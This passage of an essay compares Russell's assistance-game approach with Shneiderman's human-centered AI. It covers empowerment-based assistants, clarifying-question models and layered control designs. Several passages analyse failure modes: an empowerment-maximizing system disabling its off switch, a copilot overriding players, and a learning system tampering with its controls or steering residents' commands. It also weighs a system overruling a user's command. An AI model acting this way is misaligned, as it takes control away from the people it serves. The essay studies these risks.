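Maes argued for "software agents", programs that learn a person's habits and interests, keep track of them as they change, and act without waiting for instructions. One of her group's agents, Letizia, watched someone browse the web and looked ahead for linked pages that might interest them. Another, Kasbah, bought and sold things. The owner of a used CD could tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and finish within two months, and it would negotiate by itself. Maes thought people would have to delegate because the web was too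 large and disorderly for anyone to manage by hand. She also pointed out that some jobs are not worth doing oneself, and said she would take her car to a mechanic even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine.

Shneiderman demonstrated his FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as colored dots arranged by year and popularity. People narrowed them down with sliders that updated the screen within a tenth of a second. In another display, each dot represented one of 4,700 young offenders, and its height showed how many days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Many dots were far above the 25-day limit. Some formed lines that looked like a bug, but these dots represented people from one county whom police had brought in on the same day on the same drug charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern a person might notice. His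 main worry was that if people thought of the computer as the one acting, they would stop holding its programmers and operators responsible.

By the end, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than their titles suggest. Maes said that agents complement good interfaces rather than replace them, that users must understand what an agent does, and that they must never feel out of control. She imagined an agent that would highlight promising films on Shneiderman's display. Shneiderman conceded "half a point," agreeing that software could adapt freely below the surface, as a car engine does, if what the user saw remained predictable.

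Maes and Shneiderman had also been working on different problems. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman's users were mostly professionals with well-organized data, while hers were untrained people using a constantly changing web. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes said she had chosen applications in which mistakes did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Shneiderman answered that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed, so the system has to be predictable.

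An incident at the second debate shows how one fault can suggest two kinds of research. Maes had called Shneiderman's autofocus camera a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with that camera, and almost all of his pictures came out blurred. The camera had focused on the center of the frame, where there was a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it without knowing how it focused, and the manufacturer for not providing feedback. A researcher in Russell's program would add that the camera had a poor model of what people want to photograph.

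Maes's agents, like Russell's machines, learn preferences from behavior and act on them. But she dealt with the risk of error largely by choosing tasks where errors did little harm, whereas Russell wants a theory that still works when errors could be disastrous. Shneiderman opened his 2021 essay with these debates and presented human-centered AI as a continuation of his side.

### Rationalism and empiricism

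Shneiderman explains the split as one between rationalism and empiricism. "Rationalism vs Empiricism" was already a heading in Shneiderman's slides for a talk at Stanford in October 2019. In the 2021 essay, Shneiderman connects rationalism with Aristotle and empiricism with Leonardo da Vinci. Rationalists trust logic, fixed categories and formal methods, and can work without leaving the laboratory or even the living room. Empiricists observe the world, as Leonardo did when he studied birds in flight. Shneiderman thinks that rationalism dominates AI and that much human-centered work is based on observing people.

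Assistance-game researchers do not belong entirely on the rationalist side, because they study people too. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their assistants with real players, as did Fern and colleagues. Russell's third principle, that machines should learn preferences from behavior, is also empiricist in the ordinary sense of the word.

Shneiderman could answer that these are the wrong kind of studies. He classes controlled laboratory experiments as a rationalist method, which he uses but supplements by watching people at their own work, sometimes for weeks. In the Minecraft study, the researchers chose the task, gave each player a blueprint and brought people in mainly to test a finished assistant, without first asking builders what help they wanted. "Rationalism" is a confusing name for this real difference in method, which is between studying people in a laboratory and studying them at work.

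Writers also apply the philosophical labels differently. Shneiderman counts neural networks as rationalist, though they learn from data, and puts the philosopher David Hume among the empiricists on his own side. Pinker, in his debate with Russell, traces neural networks to Hume's empiricism and contrasts them with older AI based on symbols and rules. If the same technology can be on either side, the contrast between rationalism and empiricism does little to explain why the two programs separated.

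Russell has a more practical reason for preferring proofs. He told Pinker that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations without finding a fault that made some results wrong. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, would have found it. Russell doubts that anyone could test a machine more powerful than humanity well enough to trust it, because the tests would have to cover all the ways it could use the world to achieve its objective. He concedes that proving such a machine safe would be far harder than verifying a chip. The proofs about assistance games also rely on assumptions about human behavior, which researchers have to check by studying people.

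### Agent or tool

Shneiderman accepts emulating human behavior as a goal for science, but not as a guide to designing products. He set out this view in his 2020 article *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals*, which cites Russell when describing the goal of emulation.

That is a poor guide to what Russell worries about. In the debate with Pinker, he stressed that engineers who build capable programs and psychologists who explain the mind have been doing different things since about the 1960s. He said the Go-playing program AlphaGo searches through long sequences of moves in a way that is "completely non-human". A machine also doesn't have to resemble a person to cause the harm he fears. He said the algorithms that choose what people see on social media do not know that human beings exist. He also liked an argument by the computer scientist Danny Hillis that treats the fossil fuel industry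 as a machine that maximizes profit and has outwitted everybody else. Russell asks what a system is optimizing and whether people can correct it, and these questions apply to a product that Shneiderman would call a tool.

Russell and Shneiderman do not appear to have discussed each other's programs in a published exchange. Shneiderman's temperament may be one reason. In the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman Proposes Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, he objects to a New York Times profile that portrayed him as a critic of AI, and says he prefers to offer positive visions of design.

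Pinker's side of the 2020 debate is probably the closest substitute. Like Shneiderman, Pinker wanted engineers to build tools for specific problems, and he saw no reason to give a general goal-seeking system wide powers. He compared intelligent machines to his iPhone, which does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet. If companies followed Pinker's advice, they would prevent many of the failures Russell describes. Russell answered that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on research that could produce systems with global consequences. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with few instructions, which supports Russell's point.

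### How capable machines would become

The clearest disagreement is about what machines could ever do. In 2021 Shneiderman urged readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines could exceed or replace "any meaningful notion of human intelligence, creativity, and responsibility". He argued that machine learning repeats the past, and that machines lack curiosity and common sense. AI research seemed shallow to him compared with what people do when they formulate problems, find innovative solutions and challenge existing beliefs.

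AI has since done two of those three things in mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that in October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponentially long to solve. Many other results had relied on it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) says that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

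People had still chosen the questions and improved on some of the answers. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. But solving problems that experts had failed to solve is creative by any ordinary standard, so Shneiderman's claim about intelligence and creativity no longer holds for mathematics.

Much of human-centered AI never depended on that claim. The lockout on a pain pump blocks an overdose whether the software choosing the dose is simple or advanced. Logs, reversible actions and independent oversight are useful whenever a system can make mistakes, and capable systems still make them. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Shneiderman's view that people are responsible for what their machines do is a moral and legal position, which no theorem can refute. The same is true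 of the value of doing things oneself, and people kept playing chess after computers became better at it.

Shneiderman's forecasts are more open to doubt. He expected AI to give people "superhuman capabilities" through powerful tools, and he thought such "supertools" were more likely than machines that act as partners. If no machine can match human judgment, a person with a good tool should usually do better than a machine alone, and a person should be the best backup when something unexpected happens. Experiments on people working with AI also suggest that both conclusions now have to be tested task by task.

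Shneiderman's requirement that users be able to anticipate what a system will do is a harder case. A photographer can learn what a camera will do with a bright sky, but nobody could have anticipated the details of a proof that experts had failed to find. Mathematicians can check such a proof afterward. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that about 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can verify. Few other kinds of work have a checker that reliable, so replacing anticipation with checking would be much harder in a hospital or a bank.

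Russell's forecasts were cautious too. In 2020 he expected superintelligent AI by the end of the century, later than most experts in the field. He told Pinker that his response to people who said that making deep learning systems a thousand times larger would make them more intelligent than humans was "I just smile." He expected the field to stall unless it brought back older ideas about knowledge and reasoning. Russell and Shneiderman therefore both doubted that the methods of the time would be enough to surpass human intelligence, but they differed over whether machines could do so at all. Russell thought they probably would, which gave him a reason to study their objectives decades in advance, while Shneiderman did not believe in such machines and had little reason to design for them.

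### Two studies of a wider divide

Two 2026 studies examine a related split between AI safety, which includes much of Russell's work, and AI ethics, which studies harms such as unfair decisions about loans or jobs. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. They took 1,775 ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

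A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then sorted the papers into four groups:

| Treatment of the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no engagement | about 96% | about 95% |
| Rejects its framing | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Includes its concerns without discussing its positions | 1.36% | 2.71% |
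| Works on a shared problem and engages with its positions | 1.19% | 2.14% |

All but 163 papers fell into the first group, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement" and define as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields. But their scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about a bug in a learning algorithm would land in the same group just because ethics was not its subject. The papers were also hard to judge. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, their agreement with the model was modest at first. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later agreement is a weaker check than two independent judgments would be.

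Much of the work in the few papers that do engage bears on Russell's program. Reward modeling, the attempt to learn what people want, comes up in 25 percent of the papers that work on a shared problem and 38 percent of those that reject the other side's framing, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. Some critics ask whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target, the objection Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise to adding up preferences. Others say, much as Shneiderman did in 2021, that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that deployed systems often lack.

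The figures do not measure how often Russell's and Shneiderman's followers read each other's work. The ethics papers come only from conferences on ethics and fairness, and the collection leaves out conferences on human–computer interaction, where researchers on interfaces and user control largely publish.

The second study, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17, about their research methods. The survey participants were 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or related work. They rated how useful studying people and other methods, such as automated benchmarks, would be for research on four risks that ranged from the erosion of skills to human extinction.

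For serious risks that already exist, the social researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points higher than other methods, while the technical researchers rated them only about 0.42 points higher. For minor future risks, the same estimates imply that the technical researchers slightly prefer the other methods. The technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less often than the social and governance researchers.

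This gives some support to Shneiderman's view that technical training leads researchers away from studying users. Bo and colleagues add that RLHF treats people as a training signal rather than as the subject of research, and the same is true of much work on assistance games. But researchers in every discipline compared said they would value doing more research with people. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the largest barrier (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3), while a preference for not doing such research scored only 1.3. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had given up a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000.

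Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so their participants were probably more open to other methods than the field as a whole. They did not ask participants about assistance games or Shneiderman's framework. Their results suggest that some AI researchers who never watch a user at work are short of money and time, constraints that Shneiderman's contrast between Aristotle and Leonardo leaves out.

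## Designs that join goal learning with user control

A machine that learned what people want and also gave them controls that always worked might seem to satisfy both programs. Researchers have taken several approaches to designing such a machine, and the simplest case involves a few toy blocks.

### Correcting a robot with one block

In the puzzle from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. Only the person knows which of two four-block shapes they should build, a low one or a tall one. After two moves, one block stands on top of another and each player has one block left. The low shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack, while the tall shape needs one beside it and one on top. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

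The person moves first. A robot that reads actions literally assumes that the person chooses as if working alone. Someone who wants the low shape has to place the block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so the robot expects this person to choose the side half the time. If $b$ is the robot's initial probability for the low shape, then a block at the side raises it to

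$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

At $b=0.2$ this is one third. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot becomes certain that the goal is the tall shape, because only that shape has a third block there, and it adds the side block to complete it. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a person who wants the low shape can't get it with any move. This robot is uncertain about the goal and learns from what the person does, as Russell recommends, but the person still can't correct it.

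Lazarski and Fisac have the robot treat the person's block as a deliberate signal. The robot first computes how people would play if they knew their partner was a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes. By their formulas, with $b=0.2$ and the noise level used in their plots, someone who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side, because a block on top leaves the literal robot in no doubt about the goal. Someone who wants the low shape can expect 0.68 from the side and −0.24 from the top. Since the best first move depends on the shape wanted, a robot that expects people to play this way can conclude from a block at the side that the person wants the low shape, however unlikely that shape seemed at first.

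The proof requires perfectly rational people. Every goal also needs a move of its own, so two possible moves can distinguish at most two shapes. And signaling has to cost nothing, which is true here because starting on top is as good a route to the tall shape as starting at the side. Lazarski and Fisac report no tests with people, who may not know that their first block is a signal. If one person in five wants the low shape, the robots would build the right shape this often:

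| | People who place blocks as if working alone | People who signal |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |
| Signal-reading robot | 60% | 100% |

With people who don't know the convention, the signal-reading robot does worse, because it misreads everyone who wants the tall shape but starts at the side. But those people can learn to start on top next time. With the literal robot, one person in five never gets the right shape, however much they learn. Lazarski and Fisac similarly argue that reading actions as signals gives people more control over the outcome, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate.

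A designer in the human-centered program would probably find this convention too obscure. A screen could instead show both shapes, highlight the robot's current guess and let the person tap the other one. That would also correct the robot in one move, and people could use it without ever having thought about how the robot reasons.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Another way to avoid a wrong guess is not to guess. In assistance by *empowerment*, the machine tries to increase what the person can bring about, whatever the person's goal may be. Klyubin and colleagues defined the measure in 2005:

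$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(a;\,s_T\mid s)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the person's actions $a$ reveals about the later state $s_T$, given the starting state $s$. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. If actions have predictable effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that controls four doors. When all of them are shut, the person can only stay put, which counts as 0 bits. Opening door B makes two places reachable (1 bit), and opening C as well makes three (about 1.6 bits). Door A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so opening them adds nothing. A robot that tried to infer the destination might open B when the person wanted C. The empowerment robot opens both, and the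 person walks through whichever they want. Like Shneiderman, Du and colleagues want machines to amplify people's abilities rather than replace them.

In one test, blocks trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know where the person wanted to go. When the assistant inferred the goal from a list of two that included the right one, the person always reached it, in 2.57 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55 percent when the list left out the true goal and to 50 percent when it included every square. The assistant sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside it, giving no further clue. With the empowerment assistant, the person always succeeded but needed 4.8 steps.

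Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a craft down between two flags. A software copilot, which could not see the flags, adjusted the players' inputs. Players landed successfully 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that also received a small bonus for empowerment. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player's attempts to land and hovered instead, because a hovering craft can reach more places than one that has landed.

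Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a variant called *effective empowerment*. It counts only the influence that people exert through the choices they actually make, so the assistant gets no credit for options they never use. Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\le\frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $J$ is the person's average reward, $\beta$ is how reliably the person chooses well and $e$ is about 2.718. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees some reward. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen, which is unrealistic, since hardly anyone wants a living room at 5 degrees.

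They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which a simulated cook and an assistant prepare dishes together. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

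The assistant that used effective empowerment performed best in every kitchen. But the assistant that inferred the reward never clearly did better than random moves, so the comparison shows little about what a good goal-learning assistant could do.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that completes code. A long suggestion often begins well and then makes a decision that the programmer would have made differently. Their assistant learns to write only as far as the code is predictable. During training, it practices on the longest continuation $\ell$ of a program that satisfies

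$$-\log\hat\pi(\ell)<\eta$$

where $\hat\pi(\ell)$ is the probability that a language model gives the continuation and $\eta$ is a threshold. The assistant fills in routine code and stops where the program could go several ways.

In a study with 18 programmers, 78 percent said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. They accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 percent of the other's, and it made fewer of them, about 208 per person instead of 333. By these figures, programmers accepted slightly fewer suggestions on average, about 17 instead of 21, but had about 120 fewer to dismiss, so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. The assistant's rule has a gap, because predictable code can still contain an important decision, such as how long to keep customers' data.

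Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of the assistance game, in which the empowerment measure stands in for the reward that only the person knows. With that substitution, however, the machine is again maximizing a fixed objective, as in Russell's standard model. Disabling its own off switch would normally lower its score, because people would have one less option, but it might still do so if that let it open up many other options for them. Myers and colleagues give a more ordinary example of how the measure can fail. Parents have fewer choices of where to go on vacation, so an assistant that maximized empowerment could discourage people from having children.

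Designers also have to decide whom to empower. A manager's scheduling assistant could keep booking the few good meeting rooms and leave the rest of the team unable to plan. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure how far a bystander's empowerment falls below what it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. In simulated grid worlds, an assistant trained to empower one person disempowered a bystander in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on the conditions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that machines instead maximize a fair combination of everyone's power, now and later. This protects bystanders, but designers must again decide how to weigh people against each other, now comparing their power instead of their preferences.

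### Assistants that ask

A machine can also ask people what they want, as in an assistance game. Ellis and colleagues object that questions interrupt people and can make an assistant a burden.

Developers can train assistants to ask clarifying questions without solving a full assistance game. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes training a model with reinforcement learning and 25,000 synthetic conversations that include ambiguous requests. A second language model grades the questions. The trained model's success rate was 80 percent higher than the original model's and about 5 percent higher than Claude Sonnet 4's. Its conversations were also shorter, so its questions seem to have saved more time than they took.

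Work from 2026 shows that asking clarifying questions is only part of the problem. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores assistants by how much value they lose compared with a reference policy for asking. Models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how efficiently they asked, how well they coped with different kinds of users and when they stopped asking. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separates deciding whether to ask from answering correctly once the user has cleared up the ambiguity, and finds that models have more trouble with the second.

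To train an assistant to ask at the right time, someone must also decide which requests are ambiguous. The method in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards questions for the information they bring and uses human annotators' labels to teach the assistant when to ask. The paper warns that the assistant may work less well for groups whose phrasing differs from what the annotators expected. The method's simulated user is also unrealistically cooperative. According to *Let Me Clarify* (2026), clarifying behavior "remains scarce in practice", and a request that is ambiguous from one user may be clear from another.

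The assistant in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* comes closest to joining the two programs, because it accepts instructions about how to handle its uncertainty. It can guess what the user means, answer several interpretations at once or ask a question. Each request includes numerical penalties, and the assistant adjusts its behavior to them, even at values not used in training. For example, if a question would add 3 points on average, the assistant should ask when the user sets the penalty for a question at 1 and guess when it is 4.

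A slider for how readily the assistant asks questions would be a control of the kind Shneiderman recommends, since people could see it, move it and soon learn its effect. But an assistant that is confident and wrong would not ask at any setting, so the user also needs a way to intervene without being asked.

### Proposals to merge the fields

In a very short paper, *HCC Is All You Need*, Gilbert (2024) argues that AI alignment, or at least the "sensible" kind, is already a type of human-centered computing, the field that includes human–computer interaction. Alignment researchers want a complex technology to do what people want, and human-centered computing has worked on that for more than 40 years. Its researchers have asked which people a design is for, how to find out what those people want, how stable their wishes are and whether those people can help with the design. Gilbert wants alignment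 researchers to use this work instead of reinventing it under new names.

Much of Gilbert's list matches the open problems in Russell's program. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that somebody has to decide which of a person's actions count as mistakes, and human-centered computing has methods for involving users in such decisions. But the list does not include a machine capable enough to resist correction, which is the danger Russell most wants to prevent. Interviews and usability tests can show what people would want from such a machine, but not whether it would let them switch it off.

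Gilbert notes that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a funding program for human-centered computing. Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero with support from that program, through a grant to co-author Anca Dragan, and from the charity Open Philanthropy, through a grant to Russell's center. The same NSF grant supported Myers and colleagues' work on empowerment, so at least one major funder already treats such research as human-centered. The shared funding has not produced shared methods, though, since Myers and colleagues tested their assistant only with simulated people.

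In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) propose a broader merger. After reviewing more than 400 papers, most published between 2019 and January 2024, they criticize alignment research for often treating alignment as a fixed, one-way process in which the AI adapts to people. They add a second direction, "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticize, work with and adapt to AI systems. Both directions continue as long as people use the technology, because using it changes what they want from it.

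The block puzzle needs adaptation in both directions. The robot has to learn which shape the person wants, and the person has to learn that the first block is a signal. This adaptation is harmless, as is a resident learning how a thermostat works. But the resident may also come to like whatever temperature the thermostat can most easily maintain, which is the kind of change Russell worries about. Shen and colleagues stress understanding and criticism, but their definition includes both kinds of adaptation and does not say how to tell them apart. They also want AI to follow human values, meaning what people morally ought to do, as individuals or society define it, whereas Russell wants AI to satisfy preferences.

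The proposal has attracted researchers from both sides. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Alignment*, write that the human–computer interaction community had been "notably absent" from workshops on alignment. Their 2025 workshop at a machine learning conference received more than 100 submissions, and a session at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, filled its room with over 100 people. This response shows interest in collaboration between the communities, but it does not settle what a jointly designed machine should do when its user seems to be wrong.

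### Goal learning inside fixed controls

The simplest combined design lets a machine learn what people want, but only inside limits that the learning cannot change. A heating system could have three layers:

- The interlocks take priority over everything else. They shut off the boiler if there is a gas fault, and keep the bedrooms between 12 and 28 degrees whoever asks for something else.
- The residents' controls come second. A dial setting holds until somebody changes it, and the off switch works without the software's cooperation.
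- The learned model of the residents' preferences chooses among the remaining options, and asks when the answer is worth the interruption.

In symbols, the system picks

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,C(s,u)}\mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

where $U(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the residents, and $C(s,u)$ is the set of actions that the interlocks and the residents' current commands $u$ permit in state $s$. The machine learns about $U$, while the designers and residents determine $C$. Shneiderman's preferred pain pump has roughly this structure.

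Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, describes a related arrangement for personal assistants that run all day. Such an assistant might notice an urgent warning from work, a burst of family messages and a health alert, and decide for itself whether to interrupt, wait or do nothing. It does so only under a standing mandate that its user can revoke. Ferreira distinguishes revoking the mandate from shutting the system down, a power the company running it may hold. A user who withdraws permission may therefore still depend on the company to enforce that decision. The paper is theoretical, so it does not show how well people would manage such a mandate.

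The layered heating system avoids some of the worst failures of goal learning alone, because the off switch works even if the learned model has a sign error like the one Carey describes or has become too confident to defer. Residents who would rather not think about the heating could leave the dial alone and let the learned model set the temperature.

These benefits last only while the learning system cannot tamper with the controls. If it can edit the schedule that determines when the boiler responds to the dial, the schedule no longer guarantees the resident control. The limits can also distort what the system learns. If the dial stops at 24 degrees, a resident who leaves it there may want 24 or 27, and a system that doesn't account for the limit will infer that she wants 24.

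Fixed controls do not prevent the system from influencing the commands it receives, either. If the system loses points whenever a resident overrules it, it may gain by displaying the price of gas prominently when someone reaches for the dial and hiding the price at other times. The controls also protect only the people who use them. A resident who turns up the heat may make the next room too hot for her partner, who is in much the same position as the bystanders Yang and colleagues describe.

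The hardest case arises when everything works as designed and the system has good reason to think a command is a mistake. Suppose a resident turns the dial to 26 in the middle of the night. She has done this before, then woken with a headache and turned it down again. The system estimates a 90 percent chance that she will regret it, at a cost to her of 10 points. There is a 10 percent chance that she has a good reason, such as a feverish child, and then the heat is worth 20. Obeying is worth

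$$0.1\times20-0.9\times10=-7$$

Leaving the heating as it is would be worth 0. The layered system must obey, whereas a machine that acted only on its estimate of her preferences would not.

Whether the guarantee helps her depends partly on how accurate the system's estimate is. If 90 percent of such commands really are mistakes, she loses 7 points on average when the system obeys. If only 60 percent are, she gains 2, and the dial has protected her from an overconfident estimate. The break-even point is two thirds. Engineers could check the estimates by recording them without letting the system act on them, then asking residents the next day whether they were glad of the setting. This would work for common decisions with mild consequences, but rare emergencies, where errors matter most, would provide too few cases.

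The system could also ask her to confirm the setting, but she may be half asleep and confirm it without thinking. The designers still have to decide whether the system should always treat a second press as final.

Even if tests show that the system's estimates are accurate, the resident may want the dial to work every time. As with the pain pump, Russell's approach would weigh that wish against the expected benefit, while Shneiderman's would guarantee that the dial works. A device can have both a learned model and a dial, but only one can set the temperature when they conflict.

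A permission she can revoke, as in Ferreira's mandate, only moves the conflict from the request to the revocation. She could authorize the system in the afternoon to ignore her nighttime requests. If she then revokes the authorization at two in the morning and turns the dial to 26, the revocation may look as much like a mistake as the request, and the system again has to obey or overrule her.
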